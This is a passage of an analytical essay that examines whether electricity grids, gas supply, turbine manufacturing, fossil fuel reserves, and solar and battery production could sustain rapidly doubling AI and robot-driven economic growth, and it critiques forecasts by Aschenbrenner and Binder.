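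Transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and the equipment they serve, are another cause of delay. Manufacturers build large ones to order from copper and special magnetic steel. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that average delivery times in 2025 were 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants to the grid. If AI's power demand doubles every 13 months, as Dean forecasts, a transformer that a utility orders today will arrive when demand is more than four times as high. The utility has to guess that demand and pay for the equipment before the customers exist. AI servers make this harder because each rack needs far more power than before and its load can swing by more than half within a second.

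Long transmission lines take longer still, because they need approval from every state and many of the landowners along the route. American companies finished only about 55 miles of new line at the highest voltages in 2023, down from an average of about 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes how Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, already has too little power for the growth developers plan there. Goldman Sachs expects the greatest risks to reliability in the Mid-Atlantic, the Mid-Continent and the Northwest, and much smaller effects in Texas and Georgia, where companies plan more new power plants.

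Residents also object to higher bills, noise and water use. The research group Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Some developers avoid the queue for grid connections by generating power on site, usually from gas. In Memphis, xAI rented portable gas generators because the wait for grid power was too long, even though they cost much more per unit of power than a large plant on the grid.

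Aschenbrenner calls the barriers to a buildout in the United States "entirely self-made" and blames permits, regulation and climate commitments. This explanation fits the queues and transmission lines, which used to take much less time. It fits transformers less well, because manufacturers have to build factories and train workers before they can deliver more, and two decades of flat demand gave them little reason to expand.

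In *AI 2027*, the data centres that produce superintelligence have to connect to the grid in 2026 and 2027, under existing rules. Superintelligent AI could probably run connection studies in hours, and special economic zones would waive many of the permits, but those zones do not open until 2028. Faster planning therefore arrives too late for the stage where it is most needed, unless companies can do the same work with less power.

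### The argument that forecasters exaggerate

Forecasts of this kind have failed before. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the nation's electricity by 2020 and that the economy needed many more coal plants. Data centres used about 2 per cent in 2018. Investors lost money on hundreds of power plants that nobody needed. Utilities made a similar mistake in the 1970s, when they planned on the growth of the 1960s continuing.

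Grid connection requests exaggerate future demand. A developer who wants one data centre can apply in several places and build wherever power is available first, so the same project appears in several queues. Developers also tend to request a larger connection than a data centre needs at the start, since it fills up with servers gradually.

AI models are also becoming more efficient. The International Energy Agency estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap but capable model, R1, in January 2025, some analysts concluded that giant data centres might no longer be what limits AI.

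Actual use has not followed these arguments so far. The agency says that agents, video generation and other demanding uses can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text, and that the number of active users at major providers tripled in a year. World data centre use grew as fast in 2025 as the agency had projected. In the United States, grid power for data centres rose by 25 per cent in 2025 to 64.4 GW, according to S&P Global (2026), whose analysts had forecast 58 GW in June 2025.

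The 64.4 GW figure is about twice Goldman Sachs' 31 GW for the same year. It includes cryptocurrency mining, but it must also count the power data centres could draw rather than their average use. A constant draw of 64.4 GW would consume 564 TWh in a year, more than the International Energy Agency's total for all the world's data centres. Multiplying such a capacity figure by 8,760 hours therefore overstates electricity use.

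The sceptics are therefore right that connection requests add up to far more than anyone will build, but their doubts about actual consumption don't fit the record since 2024. Delays are not evidence of weak demand either, because companies that pay extra for rented generators are short of power rather than customers. The 1999 comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the coal industry was selling the fuel for the plants it recommended, whereas technology companies are spending their own money on data centres. These companies could still be wrong about how much people will pay for AI, and the International Energy Agency warns that a change in investor sentiment would slow construction.

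### Spare capacity for flexible loads

American power plants can deliver about 1,300 GW but produced an average of 500 GW in 2025. Utilities build enough to meet demand on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so many plants stand idle most of the time. A data centre that switched off during those few hours could run on the idle plants for the rest of the year, and utilities would need to build fewer new ones.

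Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 how much new load the grid could take on these terms.

| Share of its yearly electricity that the new load gives up | Equivalent hours at full power | New load the grid could take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 44 | 98 GW |
| 1% | 88 | 126 GW |

The cuts would usually last about two hours and would rarely require a full shutdown. The estimate leaves out transmission bottlenecks, so the power would not always be available where a data centre needs it.

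A data centre loses less output by cutting its power use when the grid is short than by waiting for a connection. Shutting down for 22 hours a year reduces its output by 0.25 per cent, while waiting two years for a connection loses all the output of those years. The usual objection to flexible loads is that data centres normally run as close to full capacity as they can, because their chips cost far more than their electricity. Operators could also use batteries to keep running during the cuts, and the International Energy Agency expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires new loads of 75 MW or more to be able to cut their use in an emergency.

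Flexibility provides capacity, but power plants still have to generate the energy. A new load of 76 GW would use about 660 TWh a year, 15 per cent of American generation. Most of it would have to come from gas and coal plants running longer hours, because nuclear, wind and solar plants already produce nearly all they can. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, one of the higher forecasts, projects that AI will need 75 to 100 GW of new generating capacity to supply up to 1,000 TWh a year. Even if 100 GW of new plants never stopped, they would produce only 876 TWh, so existing plants would have to supply the rest, which the paper does not mention.

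The idle capacity can also be used only once. Goldman Sachs forecasts that demand from all American data centres will double in a little under two years. At that pace, the extra load would reach 76 GW in late 2028 or early 2029 and 126 GW about a year later. In the reference case, robot factories would start to need large amounts of power at about the time data centres were using up the idle capacity.

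## Gas and oil supply

Once data centres have used up the American grid's idle capacity, further growth requires new power plants, and most developers choose gas. Gas plants run day and night, and companies can build them in a few years, while a large nuclear plant can take a decade. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, expects natural gas to provide most of the net new American power in the short term, according to a16z's *Gas-Fired Intelligence*.

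### Aschenbrenner's shale calculation

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that American shale gas could power even a 100 GW cluster. The Marcellus and Utica shales around Pennsylvania produce about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day, a third of American output. He assumes that a new well there yields 10 million cubic feet a day and that one rig drills three wells a month. By his count, the cluster needs about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months. Adding 40 rigs would have doubled the number in the Marcellus when he wrote, but the region had about 80 as recently as 2019. The power plants would cost about $100 billion and take about two years to build.

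His own inputs imply 1,850 wells, not 1,200. A 100 GW load uses 2.4 TWh a day, and he assumes that a cubic foot of gas yields 0.13 kWh of electricity, so the cluster would burn 18.5 bcf/d. To run it on 1,200 wells, the plants would have to turn two-thirds of the gas's heat into electricity, which even the best plants can't do. The table repeats the calculation for three kinds of plant. A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust of its gas turbine to make steam that drives a second turbine.

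| Plants | Share of heat turned into electricity | Gas for 100 GW | New wells | Drilling time with 40 rigs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combined-cycle plants | 55% | 14.4 bcf/d | 1,440 | 12 months |
| Aschenbrenner's yield | 43% | 18.5 bcf/d | 1,850 | 15 months |
| Small turbines without steam | 33% | 24 bcf/d | 2,400 | 20 months |

This is 13 to 22 per cent of American gas output, which was about 108 bcf/d in 2025. Newer wells are longer and produce more than Aschenbrenner assumes, but each takes longer to drill. The EIA estimates that each month of drilling by one rig in the region has recently added roughly 25 to 30 million cubic feet a day, close to the 30 million that his figures imply.

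He makes a larger error about how many new wells it would take to replace the gas the cluster burns. He assumes that a well yields 20 billion cubic feet over its lifetime and concludes that two new wells a month, less than one rig can drill, would be enough. But at 14.4 to 18.5 bcf/d, the cluster would burn the lifetime output of 22 to 28 wells every month. Drilling that many would take seven to nine rigs, and more at first, because a shale well typically loses over half its output in its first year.

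Even with these corrections, the region has had enough rigs before. Its wells are also very productive. Range Resources, a producer there, aims to raise its output by 20 per cent by the end of 2027 with only two rigs, according to Fortune (2025). But producers are cautious about drilling more and building pipelines, because they don't know how much gas data centres will need or what price they will pay.

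### How fast shale gas has grown

According to the EIA, American shale gas output rose from 1.3 trillion cubic feet in 2007 to 8.0 trillion in 2011. It doubled every 18 months, about as fast as American aluminium output during the Second World War. Growth peaked at 72 per cent in 2010. Output roughly tripled over the eight years after 2011, doubling about every five years.

Total American gas production rose by about 55 per cent in the ten years to 2023, and took about 17 years to double from its low in 2005. Aschenbrenner's statement that it has more than doubled in a decade is true only of shale gas. From 2007 to 2011, when shale production grew fastest, total production rose by only about a fifth because older kinds of wells were producing less.

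If a robot economy had to double American gas output in one year, the extra 108 bcf/d would take 10,800 wells at 0.01 bcf/d per well. Existing output would fall by roughly 30 per cent without new drilling, and replacing it would take about 3,200 more wells. At 36 wells per rig, drillers would need about 390 rigs, more than three times the number that drilled for gas in 2025. Each further doubling would need twice as many rigs. The third would need about 1,560, just under the record of about 1,600 in 2008, and the fourth about 3,100. These estimates are optimistic, since few regions have rock as good as Pennsylvania's and wells drilled early in the year would already be declining by its end.

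Pipelines would be harder to double. According to the EIA, pipelines completed in 2024 added about 6.5 bcf/d of capacity out of the main producing regions. At that rate, adding another 108 bcf/d would take about 17 years. The Mountain Valley Pipeline, which carries 2 bcf/d from West Virginia to Virginia, took six years to build, starting in 2018, mostly because of lawsuits and permits. A 100 GW cluster far from the gas would need seven to nine pipelines of that size.

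Companies could instead build the data centres and power plants at the gas field. The Baker Institute (2025) argues for this in the Permian Basin of Texas, because companies can expand the existing fibre-optic routes there faster, and probably far more cheaply, than pipelines to other regions. Robot factories gain more from being near ports and metal suppliers, so this option suits them less well.

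Current forecasts of gas growth are far below a yearly doubling. Data centres could add up to 6 bcf/d to American demand by 2030, according to JPT's *How AI's Power Appetite Is Opening a New Market for Natural Gas*. One 100 GW cluster would burn more than twice that. Luskin and Warren (2025), in *Build It and They Will Come (If You Can Power It)*, expect that gas output must rise 10 per cent over five years for data centres and another 10 per cent for exports. At that combined rate, output would double every 19 years.

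### Gas turbines

Turbines are much scarcer than gas. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most of the large ones. In mid-2026 GE Vernova had 116 GW under contract, Siemens Energy 69 GW and Mitsubishi 35 GW of large turbines, according to Jaffe (2026). In one quarter, GE Vernova signed contracts for 20 GW and shipped 3 GW.

Delivery dates for gas turbines have moved back as orders have piled up. Casey Handmer, who runs a synthetic fuel company, told Patel in *China is killing the US on energy* (2025) that buyers had already claimed every turbine due before about 2030. By July 2026, GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). In the next quarter it sold slots for 2032, and its contracts reached 122 GW, according to the German stock market article *GE Vernova Aktie* (2026). Data centres accounted for only about a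 fifth of the contracted capacity, so they are competing with utilities around the world for turbines.

GE Vernova planned to reach a production rate of 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026. In late 2025, its chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no justification yet for expanding beyond that, according to Utility Dive. At that rate, the company would need about six years to deliver the 122 GW. If it makes roughly a third of the world's gas turbines, world output would be about 60 GW a year. A 100 GW cluster needs about 110 GW of plants to allow for maintenance, which would take nearly two years of world output at that rate.

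Gas turbine makers plan to grow far more slowly than the scenarios require. Siemens Energy aims for average revenue growth of 12 to 14 per cent a year across the whole company until 2030, according to dpa-AFX's *Siemens Energy will nach Rekordjahr Tempo hoch halten*. At that rate, its revenue would double in five to six years. In the reference case, the robots built during 2031 would draw 69 GW, more than the total capacity of the gas turbines the world now makes in a year.

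American companies added more than 50 GW of gas plants in 2002 alone, and then orders collapsed. That collapse is why turbine makers are cautious and ask customers to pay early. The 2002 additions also show that 100 GW in two years is possible once the factories exist.

Some current orders may not last either. GE Vernova expects to have at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, but only about 90 GW of that would be firm orders and the rest reservations, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*. One contract covers nearly 8 GW for a site in Ohio that belongs to the Japanese investor SoftBank. SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge after revising its plans for several data centres, including that one. Cancellations would shorten the queue mainly if demand for AI weakened.

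Higher prices are a smaller obstacle. Aschenbrenner had assumed that a whole plant would cost under $1,000 per kilowatt, but Strazik called an analyst's estimate of $2,500 a practical illustration of the American market. At that price, 100 GW would cost $250 billion instead of under $100 billion. AI companies can afford this, because a gigawatt of AI computing earns $10–12 billion a year, according to SemiAnalysis, and about three months of that revenue would cover the $2.5 billion cost of a gigawatt of plant capacity.

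Companies that can't wait for large turbines use smaller machines. xAI has put more than 500 MW of turbines near its data centres, many of them on trucks. A 100 GW cluster would need about 200 times that capacity. Smaller machines waste more heat than a combined-cycle plant, so a cluster that relied on them might need about 1,000 more gas wells. Strazik expects large turbines to prevail in the 2030s because of their economics.

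A robot economy could also use car factories to make generator engines. The world makes about 3.3 million cars in two weeks. If their engines were converted to burn gas and each ran a generator at a steady 30 kW, they would supply 100 GW. Car engines last only around 5,000 hours, so they would need replacing roughly every seven months. This is wasteful, but it suggests that a shortage of turbines would not stop an economy that could convert factories quickly.

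More turbine factories would require few new mines. A large turbine weighs about 400 tonnes and delivers around 500 MW, so 100 GW of turbines would weigh 80,000 tonnes, a ninth as much as the reference case's first 12 million robots. The blades are the difficult parts because they need special alloys, precise casting and coatings made with yttrium, which is already scarce outside China.

### How much fuel is left

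In an appendix to *Part 1*, Binder estimates how much fuel it would take to build the capital of a larger economy with today's methods. The last three columns of the table show how much more equipment producers would need for each unit of fuel as they turn to deeper and poorer deposits.

| Fuel | Extracted so far | Still recoverable | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
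| Oil | 1,572 billion barrels | 1,500 billion barrels | 2 times today's equipment | Not enough oil | Not enough oil |
| Gas | 150 trillion cubic metres | 790 trillion cubic metres | 1.3 times | 2 times | 3–4 times |
| Coal | 400 billion tonnes | Over 10,000 billion tonnes | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |

The world has used about half of all recoverable oil. Binder attributes a third of the oil used so far, roughly 500 billion barrels, to building today's capital. Doubling that capital would take another 500 billion barrels, or 700 to 1,000 billion including the fuel and chemicals the economy would use during construction. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, about twice what is left. Oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated, might add 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels at a much higher cost.

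The result depends on that third, but multiplying his two inputs gives 38 to 50 per cent. Investment has averaged 25 per cent of world output, and the industries that make capital goods use 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the average industry. A commenter on the post noted two reasons for a lower share. Owners have since scrapped some of the capital, and builders use less oil than other fossil fuels because steel and cement plants burn mostly coal. The next table shows how far the remaining 1,500 billion barrels would go if every barrel went into new capital.

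| Share of past oil that built today's capital | Oil in today's capital | Largest economy that the remaining oil could build |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 786 billion barrels | 2.9 times today's |
| 33% | 524 billion barrels | 3.9 times |
| 20% | 314 billion barrels | 5.8 times |
| 10% | 157 billion barrels | 10.5 times |

If the share is 20 per cent or less, the world has enough oil to build an economy five times as large, but not to run it on oil for long. The world now burns about 100 million barrels a day, or 36.5 billion a year. An economy that burned five times as much would use up all the remaining oil in about eight years, even if construction had used none. Binder's conclusion about oil therefore holds whatever the true share is, as long as the economy keeps using oil as it does now. The economy could instead run its vehicles on electricity, or make liquid fuel from coal or gas, as some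 companies already do on a commercial scale.

Gas would last longer than oil, because the world has used only 16 per cent of the original resource. Binder attributes a quarter of past gas use to capital, a smaller share than for oil because more gas goes to heating. On his figures, an economy five times today's size would bring total extraction to 48 per cent, and one ten times today's size would bring it to 88 per cent. He expects shortages to begin when the economy is about eight to ten times as large as it is now.

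Yearly output would be a limit much earlier. Doubling the world's electricity use from its 2025 level with new combined-cycle plants would take another 5.4 trillion cubic metres of gas a year. The world now produces a little over 4 trillion for all purposes, so gas output would have to more than double. The fastest growth on record came from shale fields that were small at the time.

Coal would not run out at any of these sizes, but mining it would take more labour. A miner produces 29 tonnes an hour in the surface mines of the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, but only 2.4 tonnes in the underground mines of Appalachia. Chinese mines already average 600 metres deep, and over half of China's remaining coal is below 1,000 metres.

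### Carbon dioxide

Binder's shares also give a rough figure for emissions. Today's capital took about 500 billion barrels of oil, 38 trillion cubic metres of gas and 130 billion tonnes of coal to build. Burning a barrel of oil emits about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a thousand cubic metres of gas about 1.9 tonnes, and a tonne of coal about 1.8 tonnes. Building the same capital again with the same fuels would emit about 520 billion tonnes, or about 14 years of the world's current fossil fuel emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, so this would add about 0.23 °C.

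Three doublings would emit seven times as much as the first alone and add about 1.6 °C of warming, more than has occurred so far. In the reference case they would take three years. The estimate leaves out the fuel needed to run the larger economy, and it is too low for the later doublings, when coal would have to replace the missing oil. Binder writes that burning coal on a large scale would be catastrophic for the climate and would probably force a switch away from fossil fuels. In his calculation, that switch slows growth unless solar panels and batteries become much cheaper.

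## Solar panels and batteries

Solar panels burn no fuel. The solar industry has also kept up fast growth for longer than any other industry compared so far. Companies installed about 0.3 GW of panels in 2000 and about 1.4 GW in 2005. The table gives later figures from IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), a yearly count by the International Energy Agency's research programme on solar power.

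| Year | Installed that year | Growth | Total at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 17 GW | – | 41 GW |
| 2011 | 32 GW | 88% | 72 GW |
| 2012 | 30 GW | −6% | 102 GW |
| 2013 | 38 GW | 27% | 140 GW |
| 2014 | 40 GW | 5% | 180 GW |
| 2015 | 51 GW | 28% | 231 GW |
| 2016 | 77 GW | 51% | 308 GW |
| 2017 | 103 GW | 34% | 411 GW |
| 2018 | 109 GW | 6% | 520 GW |
| 2019 | 114 GW | 5% | 634 GW |
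| 2020 | 146 GW | 28% | 780 GW |
| 2021 | 173 GW | 18% | 953 GW |
| 2022 | 242 GW | 40% | 1,202 GW |
| 2023 | 465 GW | 92% | 1,674 GW |
| 2024 | 602 GW | 29% | 2,276 GW |
| 2025 | 698 GW | 16% | 2,974 GW |

Yearly solar installations doubled every 1.7 years on average in the 2000s and every 3.2 years in the 2010s. Since 2020 they have doubled every 2.2 years, which is also the average since 2000. They came closest to doubling in a single year in 2023, when China's installations more than doubled, but growth slowed in each of the next two years.

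Other counts for 2025 are lower. *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026), from the European trade body SolarPower Europe, gives 664 GW, and Ember gives 647 GW. The counts differ mainly because some countries report the capacity of the inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current for the grid, instead of the capacity of the panels. Most large solar farms have 1.1 to 1.5 times as much panel capacity as inverter capacity. IEA PVPS added 65 GW to the Chinese figure to correct for this. Without that and other expert estimates, its total for 2025 is 608 GW. The gap between 608 and 698 GW is a fifth of a doubling, so it hardly affects the dates below.

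### Prices

The average panel cost about $5 per watt in 2000, $1.80 in 2010 and $0.20 in 2020. In 2025 the price rose by 9 per cent to $0.09, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. Between 2010 and 2025, the price fell by 95 per cent while total capacity rose 73-fold, or a little over six doublings, so the price fell by about 38 per cent with each doubling of capacity. Handmer gave Patel a figure of 43 per cent, while the average since the 1970s is closer to 25 per cent.

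The recent rate is probably too high to project forward, because manufacturers have been selling at a loss. Chinese panel prices fell by more than 60 per cent from early 2023, and companies have reported almost $5 billion in losses since early 2024, according to IEA PVPS. Panels are also now a small part of the cost of a solar farm. Handmer put them at 8 cents a watt without tariffs, out of roughly a dollar for a complete American installation, so even free panels would cut the total by less than 10 per cent.

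### Factories from polysilicon to panels

To make solar panels, chemical plants purify silicon into polysilicon, which other factories melt, grow into large crystals called ingots, and saw into thin wafers. Cell factories turn the wafers into solar cells, and module factories wire the cells together behind glass. The table compares the 706 GW of modules that the industry shipped in 2025 with the capacity of each step at the end of that year. The figures come from *ITRPV 17 Edition* (2026), a yearly survey of solar manufacturers by VDMA, the German engineering association.

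| Step | Capacity at the end of 2025 | Module shipments as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon, ingots and wafers | Over 1,230 GW | 57% |
| Cells | 1,260 GW | 56% |
| Modules | 1,460 GW | 48% |

Enerdata's *Global solar PV market trends 2026* gives different figures, 643 GW of shipments and 1,315 GW of module capacity, but they also imply that about half the capacity was idle.

More solar manufacturing capacity will probably stand idle in 2026. SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall by 8 per cent to 612 GW, which would be the first fall in over 20 years by its count. China accounts for the decline. A change in how the country pays for renewable power led developers to finish projects before June 2025, and they installed 111 GW in May alone. PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025* reports that the Chinese industry association expects China to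 add 180 to 240 GW in 2026, measured by inverter capacity, down from 315 GW in 2025.

China has more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity at every step of solar panel manufacturing, and nearly all of it for wafers. Manufacturers held back output in late 2024 and early 2025, which helped steady prices for a while, according to IEA PVPS. Europe can make only 10.8 GW of modules a year and has almost no cell or wafer factories left.

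If all the idle capacity were usable, output could rise about 1.7-fold before polysilicon and wafers ran short. That is 0.8 doublings, or about ten months of growth if output doubles every year. After that the industry would need new factories. A module line takes well under a year to set up, but a polysilicon plant usually takes one to three years because it is a large chemical works. Handmer thinks the United States could build the whole chain in two years or less if cost did not matter. With a two-year build time, yearly doubling would require three times as much capacity under construction as in operation, as with steel mills.

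### When panels would match world electricity and energy use

Suppose annual panel production doubles every year from 700 GW in 2025, and every panel is installed. At the average output of 11 per cent of capacity used earlier, each gigawatt produces 0.96 TWh a year. The world used 31,779 TWh of electricity in 2025, and uses about 165,000 TWh of energy of all kinds a year, counting the heat in fuels.

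| Year | Panels made that year | Total at the end of the year | Share of world electricity use | Share of world energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 700 GW | 3,000 GW | 9% | 2% |
| 2026 | 1,400 GW | 4,400 GW | 13% | 3% |
| 2027 | 2,800 GW | 7,200 GW | 22% | 4% |
| 2028 | 5,600 GW | 12,800 GW | 39% | 7% |
| 2029 | 11,200 GW | 24,000 GW | 73% | 14% |
| 2030 | 22,400 GW | 46,400 GW | 141% | 27% |
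| 2031 | 44,800 GW | 91,200 GW | 276% | 53% |
| 2032 | 89,600 GW | 180,800 GW | 548% | 106% |

The panels would match present electricity use during 2030 and present energy use by the end of 2032. Those made in 2031 alone would match present electricity use, and those made in 2033 alone would match present energy use. If annual panel production stayed at 700 GW until the end of 2028 and then began to double, as the reference case assumes for robots, all these dates would be three years later.

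The years would be the same if average output were 13 per cent of capacity instead of 11. The 13 per cent follows from an IEA PVPS estimate that the panels in place at the end of 2025 could produce 3,378 TWh a year. An economy that ran on electricity would need less energy in total, because electric motors waste much less than engines. If half the energy were enough, panels would match it in 2031.

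SolarPower Europe forecasts a total of 6,600 GW for 2030, a seventh of the figure in the table. The industry group bases its forecast more on customers' plans than on idle factory capacity, and expects grids to limit growth. IEA PVPS also finds that permits and grid connections now hold back more projects than panel prices do. A robot economy could avoid some of these limits by building solar farms next to its factories.

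Powering only the robots would be far easier. The reference case adds about 1.1 billion robots during 2035. At 1 kW per robot, they would need about 10,000 GW of new panels, or 14 times the panel output of 2025. If output kept doubling every 2.2 years, it would reach 23 times the 2025 level by 2035. That growth could power the new robots until about 2036, although by then they would take most of the panels produced.

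### Land, glass, aluminium and silver

American solar farms take up roughly 11 to 17 square kilometres per gigawatt, because builders leave gaps between the rows to keep panels from shading each other. At that density, matching the world's electricity use would take 360,000 to 560,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Germany at the low end and France at the high end. Matching all energy use would take 1.9 to 2.9 million square kilometres, about a fifth to a third of the Sahara. If energy use then doubled five or six times, the solar farms would cover all the land on Earth.

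The table gives typical material intensities for the panels alone, without mounts and cables. The last column assumes that solar panels could use all of today's output.

| Material | Per gigawatt | For 700 GW | Share of world output | Doublings until panels need it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 45,000 tonnes | 32 million tonnes | About a third of flat glass | 1.7 |
| Silver | 9 tonnes | 6,300 tonnes | 24% of mine output | 2.0 |
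| Aluminium, for frames | 7,000 tonnes | 4.9 million tonnes | 7% | 3.9 |

Glass has the smallest margin, but its raw materials are sand, soda ash and limestone, so a shortage would last only until companies had built more furnaces. Silver output is harder to expand because most silver, like dysprosium, is a by-product of mining other metals, in this case lead, zinc, copper and gold. If panel output doubled every year from 2025, panels made in 2027 would need as much silver as all mines produce now. Enough panels to match world electricity use would contain about 300,000 tonnes of silver, nearly half of known reserves, and enough to match world energy use would contain more than twice the reserves.

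Silver is still unlikely to stop the growth. It forms the thin lines that collect current on the front and back of each cell, and manufacturers have cut the amount per watt by more than half in a decade. Some are now replacing it with copper, which conducts almost as well but needs a barrier layer to keep it out of the silicon. This would add well under 1 per cent to the copper a solar farm already contains. Changing the production lines would take time, so in a scenario with yearly doubling, factories would need to switch in the first two years.

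### Batteries for the night

Factories made roughly 1.6 TWh of lithium-ion batteries in 2025, mostly for cars, compared with about 0.3 TWh in 2020. Output doubled about every two years, much as it did for solar panels. Battery factories could make more than 3 TWh a year, so close to half their capacity is also idle. About four-fifths of the total capacity is in China.

The storage a solar-powered factory needs depends on how often it can stop. Handmer described to Patel a data centre in Texas that runs 99.99 per cent of the time on solar power alone. For each megawatt of constant load, it would need 24 MWh of batteries, a full day's supply. Texan panels average about 25 per cent of their nameplate output, so 4 MW of panels would produce enough over a year. He multiplies that by 2.5, to 10 MW, to cover dull winter weeks.

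| Constant load | Panels | Batteries | Years of 2025 panel output | Years of 2025 battery output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 10 MW | 24 MWh | – | – |
| 100 GW | 1,000 GW | 2.4 TWh | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| World electricity use, 3,600 GW on average | 36,000 GW | 87 TWh | 52 | 54 |

If battery output doubled every year from 2025, total production would pass 87 TWh in 2030, the same year panels would match world electricity use. Panels and batteries are therefore about equally far from supplying the world at that growth rate. The United States installed 43 GW of panels in 2025, and at that rate it would take 23 years to install enough to power a 100 GW cluster.

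Handmer allows 10 acres (0.04 square kilometres) for the 10 MW of panels, which leaves almost no space between them. With ordinary spacing, the solar farm for a 100 GW cluster would cover about 11,000 to 17,000 square kilometres instead of 4,000.

A site would need fewer panels if it had another source of power for bad weather. Patel cited an estimate by Vernon that diesel generators supplying a tenth of the electricity in winter would cut the number of panels by 60 per cent. The generators would burn little fuel, but on the worst days they might have to supply most of the power, so a large cluster would again need many engines or turbines.

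Binder's earlier calculation for an economy powered by solar panels used four-hour batteries, which can deliver their full power for four hours. A reader of the first post in his series objected that this is not nearly enough for reliable power, and Binder agreed. How long such a battery lasts depends on its size relative to the load. A 4 MW battery paired with the 4 MW of Texan panels would hold 16 MWh, enough to supply 1 MW through a winter night but not through several cloudy days. A 1 MW battery supplying the same load would be empty before midnight. Binder's growth rate of 0.45 a year with solar panels and batteries is therefore probably too high for factories that must run continuously, such as aluminium smelters.

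Lithium would also limit battery production for a time. A battery needs about 0.1 kg of lithium per kilowatt-hour, so 87 TWh would take 8.7 million tonnes. That is less than a third of reserves but 30 years of mining at the 2025 rate. Sodium batteries, which several Chinese companies already make, would avoid the problem, though they are heavier.

### Why energy payback time limits growth

Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce the energy that building it took. If the payback time of solar panels is two years, a hundred panels produce enough energy in a year to make 50 more, provided they power nothing else. Even with free labour and unlimited materials, the number of panels can then grow at a rate of at most 0.5 per year. In general, the maximum growth rate is one divided by the payback time.

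In the fourth part of his series, Binder extends the same idea to other industries. A steel mill's payback time, for example, is how long it must run to make all the steel needed to build one, including the steel in its suppliers' machines. The table gives his results for the American economy with robots in place of workers, plants running nearly non-stop and no provision for human staff. In the right-hand column, electricity from large solar farms replaces fossil fuels.

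| Industry | Payback time with today's energy | Payback time with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Fastest growth of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

With solar power, generating electricity has by far the longest payback time, at about 1.6 years, or about 20 times that of machine tools. This alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year. Including the other industries' needs lowers the Von Neumann growth rate to 0.48, so the economy doubles every 17 months. Engineers who add up the energy needed to make each part of a silicon solar farm get a payback time of about a year, which is reasonably close to 1.6. Some published payback times are much shorter because they count each unit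 of solar electricity as the larger amount of fuel that a power station would have burned to produce it.

The reference case needs a growth rate of 0.69. At 0.48, output would double fewer than five times in seven years instead of seven times, and at the end of 2035 it would be less than a quarter of the reference figure. An economy like the one in the reference case would therefore have to burn fossil fuels for longer or build solar farms with less energy and material.

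Solar power would not need an extreme improvement for output to double every year. If energy were free, the economy in Binder's calculation could grow at about 1.5 a year, doubling every five and a half months. With solar power, it doubles every 17 months. Interpolating between the two suggests that a payback time of about 0.9 years would allow output to double every year. Chinese developers already build solar farms at roughly half the American cost per watt. Part of that difference comes from wages and permits, which Binder's calculation already mostly leaves out, but some comes from cheaper mounts and equipment.

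### Binder's short-lived solar system

Most of the material in today's panels is there to keep them working for 25 years or more. Binder argues that this is wasteful in an economy that doubles every few months, since a panel only needs to last long enough to generate the energy for making many others. With help from the AI model Claude, he designed a solar power system to last one year, making each part as light as its function allows.

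The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, compared with more than 10 kg for an ordinary glass panel. Machines would roll it out on the ground and staple it down. Instead of silicon, the film uses two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very well. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper one absorbs visible light and the lower one infrared. At a sunny site, the film would deliver 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night.

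The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55 per cent of the electricity put into them, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for lithium-ion batteries. Binder accepts the loss because lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material per unit of energy stored, and iron ore costs almost nothing.

Building the whole system, with power lines to a site 1,000 km away, would take 0.90 million joules for each watt it delivers. One watt is 86,400 joules a day, so the system would deliver as much energy as it took to build in 10.4 days. Cables, converters and power lines account for 64 per cent of the energy needed to build it, batteries for 19 per cent and panels for 17 per cent. If the factories stood beside the panels, the time would fall to 4.3 days. With 3,000 km of power lines, it would rise to 28 days.

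The factories that make these parts also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy they are always new and have had little time to repay it. Binder therefore writes the payback time as T₀ + gK, where T₀ is the 10.4 days, g is the growth rate and K measures how much energy is tied up in factories. Since growth cannot exceed one divided by the payback time, the limit is

g(T₀ + gK) = 1

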